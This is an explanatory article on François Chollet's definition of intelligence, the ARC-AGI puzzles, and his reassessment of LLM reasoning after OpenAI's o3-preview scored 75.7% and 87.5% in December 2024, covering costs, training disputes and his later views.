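# François Chollet's reassessment of AI reasoning after OpenAI's o3

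## What Chollet believed about deep learning and reasoning, 2019 to autumn 2024

François Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a popular open-source library for building neural networks, and spent about nine years at Google. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a competition that offered more than $1 million for progress on a set of puzzles Chollet had published in 2019.

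A person or program solves these puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, by working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Most people find them easy. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, did badly on them until late 2024, and Chollet took this as evidence that such models memorise and cannot reason about new problems. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% and 87.5% in two test runs. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Both judgements rest on a distinction he drew in 2019.

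### Skill and intelligence

In his November 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it learns tasks it did not prepare for. AI researchers mostly measured skill, but a developer can always give a program skill at a task. In chess, a programmer can write a good strategy into the software, or a laboratory can generate millions of games and train on them. Either way, the program plays chess well but is useless at Go. Chess skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player had to learn the game with limited time and practice and could presumably have learned something else. In *François Chollet*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared confusing skill with intelligence to mistaking a road for the company that builds roads.

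His definition makes intelligence a ratio: how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, what it experienced in training and how far the tasks depart from that training. In simplified form,

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1: the share of a working solution that the training examples leave undetermined. If the test only repeats the training cases, it is 0.
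- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution already in the system before training starts.
- *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
- *θ* is the level of skill the system has to reach on the task.
- *ω* is the value the tester places on skill at that task.

The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through. It measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce a solution. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so the formula is more a guide to designing tests than a method of calculation.

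Invented numbers can still show how the formula behaves. Suppose two systems learn a new card game to the same standard, system A after 20 hands and system B after 80. The game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.45, both systems start with priors of 0.1, and the hands count as experience of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With *ω* and *θ* set to 1, A scores 0.45 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5 and B scores 0.45 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.5. By the formula, A is three times as intelligent as B, even though they play equally well. Writing most of the strategy into B's software in advance would not close the gap. If that raised B's priors to 0.85 and cut the experience it needed to 0.05, the denominator would still be 0.9 and the score would still be 0.5.

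Chollet left computing cost out of this 2019 ratio, though he listed it as something a tester could add. A system that spent thousands of dollars on one puzzle would therefore score no lower than one that solved it for a cent, as long as their priors and experience matched. The omission mattered little in 2019 but became very important after o3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy differed more than 1,000-fold in efficiency, and took the gap as support for his definition. That inference seems weak, because the survey measured efficiency as performance relative to cost, which the 2019 formula omits.

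### What an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle looks like

Chollet published the puzzles with the paper, as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to apply the definition. Each task has an average of 3.3 demonstrations, which pair an input grid with the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid, with every cell correct. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts, but by 2024 researchers were reporting scores based on two.

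In a simple invented task, the first demonstration's input is a black grid with a red square of four cells on the left and a single blue cell on the right. In the output, the blue cell is gone. The rule might be "keep the red shape", "keep the shape on the left" or "keep the biggest shape". The second demonstration has a single red cell on the left and a green bar of three cells on the right, and only the green bar remains in the output. That rules out colour and position. The test input has a yellow pair of cells, a blue block of six and a red block of four, so the answer is the blue block alone on black. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines of Python, but the solver has to find it from two examples, without having practised it.

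*PotARCin* (2026) explains that, under the 2019 definition, the demonstrations are the experience and the rule the solver infers from them is the skill. To hold priors constant, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge: what makes something an object, counting, basic geometry, symmetry and elementary physics, all of which a four-year-old has. The puzzles use no language because, according to ARC Prize, written English would disadvantage people who do not know it and any AI that had not trained on vast amounts of text. The aim was to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve a new kind of problem without practice.

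According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* (2024), developers in the 2024 competition could study 400 training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, but the organisers ran entries offline on 100 private tasks so that no questions could leak.

### The case against deep learning alone, 2019 and 2020

Chollet's doubts predate the puzzles and at first concerned deep learning, not chatbots. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. In September 2019, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*, 2019), he described such a network as a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs, learned almost point by point. Because the network works by interpolating between points it has seen, it needs examples packed densely across the whole range of situations where it will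 be used. To sort lists, he said, a network has to learn what the sorted version of one list after another looks like, whereas a programmer can write two nested loops that sort any list.

Chollet said that a network could in theory solve any problem if given dense enough examples, though "dense enough" could mean ten thousand examples or many trillions. He objected to this inefficiency and proposed hybrid systems as the remedy. In 2019 he described self-driving cars as already being hybrids, made mostly of hand-written software and explicit 3D models of the road, with neural networks turning camera images into a form the software could use.

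He wanted computers to write the symbolic part themselves through program synthesis, which builds a new program, usually by search, to fit given examples. The only practical use he could name was Flash Fill, an Excel feature that infers how to reformat cells from a few samples. He first compared the field to deep learning in the 1990s, then decided this was too generous, because deep learning already had backpropagation, the algorithm that makes networks trainable, and program synthesis had no equivalent yet. He still expected program synthesis to become a cornerstone of AI research over the next century, alongside deep learning.

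Fridman also raised Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues from 70 years of AI history that simple, general methods win because they exploit ever cheaper computing. Chollet agreed about the past but suspected the next 70 years would be different, since data was replacing computing as the bottleneck.

By the second interview, in 2020, OpenAI had released GPT-3, an LLM with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which seemed to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Chollet told the Lex Fridman Podcast that this would be novel and very interesting if it were real, but he thought GPT-3 was more likely recognising tasks from its training data. He expected bigger successors to write ever more plausible text without becoming factual or consistent, because plausibility was the only constraint on them. When Fridman asked whether a model with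 100 trillion parameters would be different in kind, Chollet said no. He also said that the web was finite and that OpenAI had already used most of it. As a way forward, he suggested treating such a model as a pool of common-sense knowledge and writing explicit reasoning programs on top of it.

Chollet also gave his clearest statement on testing intelligence in the 2020 interview. He said that no single task shows intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills. With unlimited data, he argued, a developer could train a car to drive itself anywhere without any real intelligence. He thought a better test would be to have the driving system learn to fly an airliner and measure how much data and human help it needed.

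### A store of small programs

From 2023 Chollet had a more specific account of how LLMs work, which he explained at length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, in June 2024. In his account, training text contains many small procedures, such as the steps for solving a kind of word problem or summarising an article. Because the model has a limited number of parameters, it must compress what it learns, so it stores reusable pieces of these procedures. A prompt then works like a query that retrieves a matching stored program, which the model runs on the new input.

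Chollet conceded that people can reasonably call this reasoning, but he reserved the stronger sense of the word for assembling a new program on the spot when no stored one fits. He gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places. He said LLMs could do it for shifts of three or five, because those are common in examples online, but failed at nine. A system that had grasped the general procedure would work with any shift. By the same logic, he dismissed a 95% score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a measure of memory, and held that GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but generalised no further.

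Patel countered that Google researchers had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, absent from its training data, and the model had learned to translate it. Chollet assumed the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its training data and reused it. He may have been right, but he offered no way to check. If every success on something new can be attributed to a template too general for anyone to identify, no such success could count against his explanation. Patel made the same objection, complaining that whenever models did handle novelty, Chollet called it interpolation. Chollet replied that if LLMs could build even simple new programs, they should be able to solve ARC puzzles whose solutions take a few lines of code, and they could not.

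### What he proposed, and what would prove him wrong

In a February 2024 thread, Chollet named two solutions: let the model adapt while it works on a new problem (test-time adaptation), or replace gradient descent with program search. In the June interview, he said that gradient descent uses computing power efficiently but needs enormous amounts of data, while program search can find a general rule from one or two examples, but the number of possible programs explodes as they get longer. So he proposed a system whose outer loop searches through programs, with one neural network suggesting the next step and another judging whether a half-built program looks promising or the search should back up.

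Chollet thought a system that could reason would be hard to build. Patel told him that friends who expected AGI soon agreed that scale alone was not enough, but thought developers could fairly easily add deliberate reasoning to an LLM within a couple of years by rewarding it for chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Chollet replied that memory was the easy part and that the architecture for reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". Of his claims that year, this was probably the most likely to be proved wrong, and he himself called it an empirical question. In a keynote at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle in August, he added that much of the apparent progress on LLMs' known weaknesses came from human annotators patching individual failures, a laborious process that leaves the models brittle.

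He also doubted that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year. Asked whether such a score would mean that LLMs were on track for AGI, he first said it would depend on how the model got there. Later in the conversation he said "Quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. A developer who generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles could score very highly just through their overlap with the test. Critics later accused him of moving the target, but he had attached this condition six months before o3.

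Chollet said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. This is harder to measure than performance on ARC, because outsiders seldom know what a company's training data contains. He also said there would be more software engineers in five years than there were in 2024. Knoop expected the ARC puzzles to take years to solve. He and Chollet had set aside $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%, which they said was roughly the average human score.

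### The evidence just before o3

The results of plain LLMs on the ARC puzzles supported Chollet's view. By his own tally, GPT-3 had scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2024, 5%. Years earlier, brute-force enumeration of programs had scored up to 50%. The LLMs compared poorly, but the earlier score also meant that a mechanical search with no claim to intelligence could solve about half the puzzles in some ARC sets.

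People got better results when they stopped asking an LLM for the answer directly. Jack Cole and his collaborators trained a tiny model of 240 million parameters on millions of generated ARC-like tasks, then briefly trained it again on each test puzzle before it answered, and scored 35%. Chollet told Patel that such a model got 1 or 2% without that last step. He was delighted that the model was at last adapting to each task, but he pointed out that a five-year-old does well on the puzzles with no practice.

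Days after the prize opened, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported a score of about 50% on the public evaluation tasks. He had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate Python programs for each puzzle and selected those that reproduced the demonstrations. This was close to the hybrid Chollet had been recommending, in which a neural network proposes programs and a conventional computer runs them. But it was hard to square with the fetching account, because GPT-4o was sometimes writing correct programs for puzzles it had presumably never seen. It did so rarely, and the search compensated by testing many attempts. Patel had already noted that on other benchmarks models went from succeeding once in a thousand tries to once in ten and then to nearly always.

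In November, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of Cole's approach made it work, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. For each puzzle, they hid one demonstration at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. They created more of these practice tasks by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids, and trained a small set of extra parameters on them for that puzzle alone. The model then answered several transformed versions of the real test, and a vote among its answers decided the final one. In a trial on 80 tasks, this method raised the number solved from 5 to 29. The model solved 16 fewer tasks when they left out the rotations and other transformations, and 7 fewer when all puzzles shared one set of extra parameters.

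"The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning" reported that a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53% on ARC's 400 public evaluation tasks, and 61.9% when combined with a program-writing method. The paper equated the higher score with the average human score on those tasks, which was well below the 85% that Chollet had quoted to Patel from a test on ordinary people.

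Akyürek and colleagues concluded that symbolic search might not be necessary and that success perhaps depended on computation at test time, in whatever form. Chollet had proposed two remedies in February, adaptation at test time and program search, and the first was now doing well without the second. But Akyürek's team had also trained its model beforehand on synthetic puzzles resembling the test, the kind of preparation Chollet had said he would discount.

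## The December 2024 test of o3 and what Chollet concluded

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1, its first "reasoning" model. Both models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a livestream to announce o3's results on Chollet's puzzles. Chollet published the details the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the tested version o3-preview and says that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

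### The scores

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 400 public evaluation tasks, which anyone can download, and 100 unpublished "semi-private" ones. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its owner's servers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the organisers made the semi-private set for such models because they did not want to expose the fully private tasks that decide the prize.

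At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran each set at two levels of computing, with 6 samples per task and with 1,024. Mitchell took a sample to be one independent attempt with the same prompt, and the final answer to be whichever one the samples produced most often. ARC Prize published these results, in which a token is a word or a piece of one:

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per task |
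|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

The semi-private scores are not whole numbers because some tasks have more than one test grid. Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few to support strong conclusions, and the margin of error on the 75.7% score is about eight percentage points either way. The public set is four times as large, but its tasks had been online for years.

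o3-preview's lead over earlier models was too large for any plausible margin of error to explain. OpenAI's GPT series had climbed only from 0% to 5% in four years. In September 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that an early version of o1 scored 18% on the semi-private tasks. Programmer Simon Willison's *Live blog* (2024) recorded the full o1's scores from the livestream as 25%, 31% or 32%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) listed them as 20.5%, 31% and 35%. On either set of figures, o3-preview more than doubled o1's best score.

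o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, scored about 50%, between o1 and o3-preview, according to Mike Knoop's list of scores, reprinted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, cited a report that o1 pro also picks the most common of several answers generated in parallel. If so, some of the difference in scores between o1 and o3-preview came from this voting rather than a better model.

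### What the extra computing bought

The semi-private rows show where the computing went. Dividing total tokens by tasks and samples gives the length of an average attempt:

- 6 samples: 33.5 million / (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens
- 1,024 samples: 5.7 billion / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens

On the semi-private tasks, attempts were equally long in both runs, so the roughly 170-fold increase in computing went into making more attempts. On the public tasks, attempts in the larger run were shorter, at about 23,000 tokens compared with 46,000 in the smaller run. The larger semi-private run took only about ten times as long per task, which suggests that OpenAI ran many attempts in parallel.

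The extra computing roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Each doubling of computing added about 1.6 percentage points to the score on average. Voting would explain both the gain and its limits. If a model finds the right answer to a puzzle in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers all differ from one another, the right answer turns up at least twice in six attempts only 58% of the time. In 1,024 attempts, it wins the vote almost every time. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, that mistake wins however many attempts it makes. More samples therefore make a model more reliable on puzzles it can already sometimes solve. The six-sample run is probably more informative about Chollet's question, which is whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule at all.

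The cost in dollars is much less certain than the token count. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models. Its January 2025 analysis listed $20 a task for the smaller semi-private run and $3,400 for the larger, which matches o1's price of $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price, and Sherwood News reported that the larger run might have cost as much as $30,000 a task. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of a later model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens. At that price, the smaller semi-private run cost about $27 a task and the larger $4,560, or $456,000 for 100 tasks. The larger run on the public set cost $1,900 a task.

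Chollet had paid people about $5 a task. At the December 2025 prices, o3-preview cost about five times as much as a person in the smaller run and about 900 times as much in the larger. ARC Prize judged the smaller run to be within its public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and ranked it first. The larger run's score of 87.5% exceeded the grand prize's threshold, but o3-preview was not eligible because the prize required entries to run offline and developers to publish their code.

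### Brute force and the cheap Kaggle entries

Spending on this scale invited the objection that OpenAI had simply bought the score. Chollet wrote in the ARC Prize post that the result was not just brute force. Mitchell had used the phrase "brute force" on social media but withdrew it in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* because a trained language model steers each attempt, which makes the process closer to heuristic search. She still objected to the amount of computing, since she had valued the puzzles partly as a test of solving new problems with modest resources.

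Chollet's comparison with brute-force enumeration, which had once reached 50%, supports his case. In September, ARC Prize had estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million candidate programs per task, whereas o3-preview's smaller run made six long attempts at each. If enumeration can solve about half of the semi-private set, that run must have solved tasks enumeration could not, amounting to at least a quarter of the set.

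The larger run is harder to defend by ARC Prize's earlier standards. In the same September post, ARC Prize had argued that a system that eventually gets the right answer might look intelligent, but not if it needs 100 guesses first. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody told o3-preview which of its attempts were right. Even so, making 1,024 attempts at a children's puzzle is inefficient, and Chollet had made efficiency the measure of intelligence.

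Chollet also disclosed that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to the 2024 Kaggle competition could now score 81% on the private tasks, higher than o3-preview's 75.7% on a different set of tasks. The best single entry had reached only about 55%, and the entrants had built their systems for these puzzles, often training them on thousands of artificial variations. So by December 2024 a score around 80% did not require a new kind of AI, but it was much more surprising from a general-purpose model, even one that had trained on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. Chollet drew the more limited conclusion that ARC-AGI-1 was "saturating", or becoming too easy to separate the best systems.

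### How he thought o3 worked

Chollet still described older LLMs as stores of small programs. In the ARC Prize post, he added that handling novelty requires both knowledge, in the form of reusable functions, and the ability to recombine those functions into a new program for the task. LLMs had more than enough knowledge but had long lacked the ability to recombine it. "The o series of models fixes that," he wrote.

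A puzzle might require finding the largest shape, reflecting it, and giving it the colour of the smallest shape. A model may have a stored routine for each step but none for the whole sequence. If it has to answer immediately, it has no suitable routine to retrieve. If it can write out its reasoning, it can identify the largest shape, use that result in the next step, and build a procedure that was not in its training data. In Chollet's terms, the chain of thought is a new program that the language model runs.

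Chollet credited the whole series, and so was also more generous to o1 than ARC Prize had been in September. ARC Prize had agreed that chains of thought let a model combine learned pieces. But it described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, still within the old paradigm of fitting a curve to data, and expected such systems to struggle with problems that required entirely new reasoning. Three months later, o3-preview solved most of the puzzles Chollet had designed to require such reasoning.

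Chollet was more tentative about how o3 worked. He wrote that "we can only speculate about the exact specifics", and that o3 "appears" to search through possible chains of thought, "presumably" with another model to evaluate them. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games such as chess and Go. AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and mostly explores the branches that its neural network rates highly. A similar search on a puzzle would propose several next reasoning steps, score them, pursue the promising ones and back up when they failed. Chollet thought this explained why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. But by the end of the post, he stated as fact that o3 worked by "LLM-guided natural language program search".

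In *OpenAI's o3*, Lambert called the references to tree search misguided. He pointed out that tens of millions of tokens would be impossible in a single response but ordinary when divided among 1,024 attempts. He saw no evidence of anything beyond one language model answering many times. In *o3, Oh My*, the blogger thezvi quoted a similar statement from OpenAI's Nat McAleese, who described o1 as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and said that o3 came from scaling up that training.

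The token counts support Lambert's view. The larger run used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle because it made 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 tokens each, so a hidden search tree isn't needed to explain the total. A model can still try an idea, reject it and start again within a single chain of thought, and one could reasonably call that search. But the model would have learned to do this in writing, without a separate evaluator or the kind of outer loop Chollet had proposed in June.

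Chollet wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything" and that nobody could have achieved it by giving GPT-4 more computing power. The second claim looks sound, since years of training larger models on more text had produced a score of only 5%. The first does not follow if o3-preview was a language model with more reinforcement learning, which would be close to the reward-based training that Patel's friends had expected to be enough. Chollet had called the architecture for reasoning the hard part, but OpenAI seems to have achieved this result without a new one.

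### Where o3 differed from his own proposal

In the ARC Prize post, Chollet said that o3 differed from the system he had been recommending because its programs were instructions in natural language, whereas he had meant programs that a computer can execute. A computer can check a Python program by running it on the demonstrations, as Greenblatt had done in June, but a model has to interpret an instruction such as "keep the biggest shape". Chollet expected that another model would have to judge whether such a program was any good, and he warned that this judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems, where it matters most.

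He also thought o3, unlike AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, could not teach itself to write and evaluate these programs. He believed it relied on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. OpenAI had not disclosed enough for outsiders to confirm this.

A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reasoning models do not necessarily need such data. It released R1 and R1-Zero, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning. In ARC Prize's January 2025 analysis, R1-Zero scored 14% on the semi-private tasks, and R1, which had learned from human examples, scored 15.8%. ARC Prize concluded that human-labelled reasoning was unnecessary in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, but that models still needed it to reason across a wider range of subjects. Both scores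 were far below o3-preview's, so it remained unclear whether the approach would work at that level. ARC Prize nevertheless expected that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human labels, which would remove one of Chollet's two reservations.

### Why he said it was not AGI

Willison noticed that the presenters on OpenAI's livestream mentioned AGI only in the benchmark's name, but other people immediately asked whether o3 qualified as AGI. Chollet replied on X that o3 was a "big milestone on the way towards AGI" but still failed a "fair number" of easy tasks, according to Sharon Goldman's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (2024). In the ARC Prize post, he took these failures as a sign of "fundamental differences with human intelligence".

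In the larger public run, o3-preview failed 34 of the 400 tasks. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* describes one whose rule most people would see at a glance. The solver must draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

But people see the grid as a picture, while o3-preview received it as rows of digits. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar found that o3-preview did better than average people on small puzzles and worse on the largest. For people, grid size made no difference to difficulty. In several failures, o3-preview seemed to have the right idea but left out a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. Bober-Irizar had no access to o3-preview, so he experimented with the smaller o1-mini. He took 39 puzzles it had solved and doubled every row and column. The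 rules stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

This weakens Chollet's use of the failures, because some of them may reflect trouble reading and writing long grids more than trouble reasoning. It also makes the breakthrough look smaller. By Bober-Irizar's estimate, earlier models struggled once a puzzle's demonstrations exceeded about 512 cells, while o3-preview could handle perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000, so a model that learned to handle slightly longer inputs could suddenly solve many more of them without reasoning much better.

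Chollet also argued that ARC-AGI-1 had never been a test for AGI. He called it a research tool for directing attention to unsolved problems, and said ARC Prize had repeated this dozens of times that year. In June he had told Patel that a fairly earned score of 80% would quite possibly put LLMs on track for AGI. The two statements are compatible, because his June answer implied roughly that such a score would be a milestone on the way to AGI, not AGI itself.

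In its place he offered the criterion that AGI will be here when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. No single score could show that this has happened, because someone might invent another such task the next day. The criterion also doesn't count tasks that are easy for AI but hard for humans, so an AI could surpass every mathematician and still fall short because of a puzzle that a child can do. Chollet's definition of AGI does seem to call for a test of this kind, but it is hard to decide how long test designers must fail before anyone concludes that no such tasks remain.

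On 6 January 2025, in a post that Willison reproduced, Chollet played down the benchmark further, calling it the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. He said that passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but little about how intelligent a system was. In December he had written that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on the puzzles. The two statements are compatible if the puzzles are easy enough, but the January post made the same result seem much less impressive.

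### His forecasts

In the December post, Chollet said early data suggested that even at high compute, o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor he planned to launch in early 2025. He expected a smart human to still score over 95% with no training. The gap would look smaller if he had used the regular humans in his AGI criterion instead.

Chollet did not say how far o3's method might scale, and thought finding its limits would take further testing. He was more confident that it would become cheaper, writing that performance for the money would "likely improve quite dramatically over the next few months and years". He told readers to plan for these capabilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline", but gave no date or price. At December 2025 prices, the six-sample run would have had to become about five times cheaper to match the $5 per task he had paid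 people.

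## Disputes over the result and o3's score on ARC-AGI-2, early 2025

### Training on the public puzzles

In a note below the December scores, ARC Prize said that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles, and had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders could not tell how much it had helped. The harshest complaint, in the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, was that OpenAI had trained the model on the test.

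That is misleading if "the test" means the unpublished tasks that produced the headline scores. Chollet had published the training set for developers to use. In its March 2025 launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) compared the training set to the symbols of school arithmetic and the evaluation tasks to algebra equations. A solver needs to know the symbols, but that is not enough to solve the equations. Jack Cole's small model provides a rough check on this, since training on millions of practice puzzles alone had got it only to 1 or 2%.

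Training o3 on 300 of the puzzles weakens the comparison with older models. OpenAI had apparently not tuned GPT-4o on them, so some of the jump from 5% to 75.7% may have come from practice. The training is also relevant to the condition Chollet had set in June 2024, that nobody should have prepared the model for the test. He had in mind hundreds of millions of puzzles, far more than 300, but he called the result a breakthrough without knowing how OpenAI had used the 300.

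The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 provided better evidence. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI had not trained this version directly on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some that were online. It scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, about ten times GPT-4o's score.

The drop from 75.7% to 53% does not isolate the effect of the training, because OpenAI also gave the released model less computing power per question and tuned it for chat and other products. The medium-effort run also returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong.

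### If there was no search

Chollet had guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought and used a second model to evaluate them, while OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed its gains to more reinforcement learning. ARC Prize kept to Chollet's account for some months. In its March 2025 results table, it labelled GPT-4.5 a "Pure LLM" and DeepSeek's R1 a "Single CoT" system, meaning one that writes a single chain of thought. It labelled o3-preview and o1 pro "CoT + Search/Synthesis". By April ARC Prize was less sure. It noted that single-chain models tended to level off at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1 and that the released o3 scored far higher, but it called its possible explanations speculative.

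Much of Chollet's theory would still apply even if o3 has no separate search, because a model can combine known pieces within one long chain of thought. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) defines test-time adaptation broadly enough to include this, listing chain-of-thought synthesis alongside symbolic program search and retraining on the test puzzle.

Chollet's explanation of why LLMs could not reason is harder to defend. In 2024 he expected the solution to be a search program built around neural networks, because gradient descent needed too much data to find new rules. If o3 is a single network that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, then gradient descent also produced its ability to recombine what it knows. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4o, shows that this can happen at least on a small scale.

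A general habit of breaking problems into steps, trying an idea and checking it could even count as one of the stored programs in Chollet's account, one that makes other programs. The difference between fetching a procedure and inventing one would then depend on how general the stored procedure is, and would no longer separate LLMs from some other kind of system.

### Whether he changed his mind

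Chollet defended his earlier position mainly by arguing about scale. According to Chollet and colleagues, developers made base LLMs more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024. Those models' scores on his puzzles barely rose, whereas models that reasoned at test time improved enormously within months, so he concluded that size had not supplied the missing ability. GPT-4.5, a newer plain LLM, fits the pattern. It scored 10.3% in ARC Prize's March table, compared with 35% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

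On this view, o3 was not an LLM in the sense Chollet had meant, a system that only fetches and applies stored programs, so it did not refute what he had said about LLMs. Willison also questioned the label, writing on the day of the announcement that he was not sure o3 "even qualifies as an LLM any more".

An obvious objection is that Chollet protects his old claim by redefining "LLM". If a language model stops counting as an LLM once it can reason, nobody can ever show that an LLM reasons. In Chollet's defence, he had named test-time adaptation as a remedy in February 2024, ten months before o3, so he did not invent the distinction to explain the result away. His claim about scale would also have been refuted if a plain model like GPT-4.5 had scored 75%.

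But he and ARC Prize did not apply the distinction consistently. When Patel suggested rewarding an LLM for good chains of reasoning, Chollet did not object that the result would no longer be an LLM. ARC Prize also placed o1 within the old paradigm three months before Chollet credited the whole o series with escaping it. The March labels also seem to depend on results. ARC Prize gave the search label to o3-preview and o1 pro, the two highest-scoring commercial systems in its table, although OpenAI had not disclosed a search in either.

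Chollet changed his mind on an important point, now accepting that a system built on a language model could solve problems it had not seen. ARC Prize wrote in March that systems like o3-preview had gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence. He kept the narrower claim that training ever larger models to predict text would not achieve this. He also still thought that the new systems were inefficient, depended too much on human supervision in training and needed further ideas to reach AGI.

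On 15 January 2025 Chollet and Knoop announced Ndea, an AI laboratory that would combine deep learning with program synthesis, as Chollet had recommended since 2019. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, he gave the company "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people. *Ndea*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, dates the company to 2024, so he may have planned it before he saw o3's scores.

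He could also see those scores as support for the plan, since in December he had called them a "clear confirmation" that guided search through programs was a powerful approach. That conclusion depends on his guess about how o3 worked. If OpenAI simply trained a language model to reason, the result is better evidence for the approach Ndea was betting against.

### Whether the puzzles measure reasoning

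Other researchers doubted that a high score showed much intelligence. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud worked at Lab42, a Swiss research institute that had hosted earlier ARC competitions. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argued that a solver with enough computing power could keep trying combinations of operations until one fit. They ran no experiment but reasoned from the structure of the puzzles that a small, fixed set of operations, such as moving, mirroring and recolouring, can express every rule, and that a solver can test each candidate rule on the demonstrations before answering.

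Pfister and Jud argued that most problems outside the benchmark do not allow this kind of trial and error. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver cannot try a thousand ways of taking a bend. People also often have to work out how to represent a problem before they can search for a solution, whereas ARC provides the representation. Pfister and Jud proposed testing systems in a range of unfamiliar simulated worlds instead, for example by having a system control a robot that builds a shelter on Mars.

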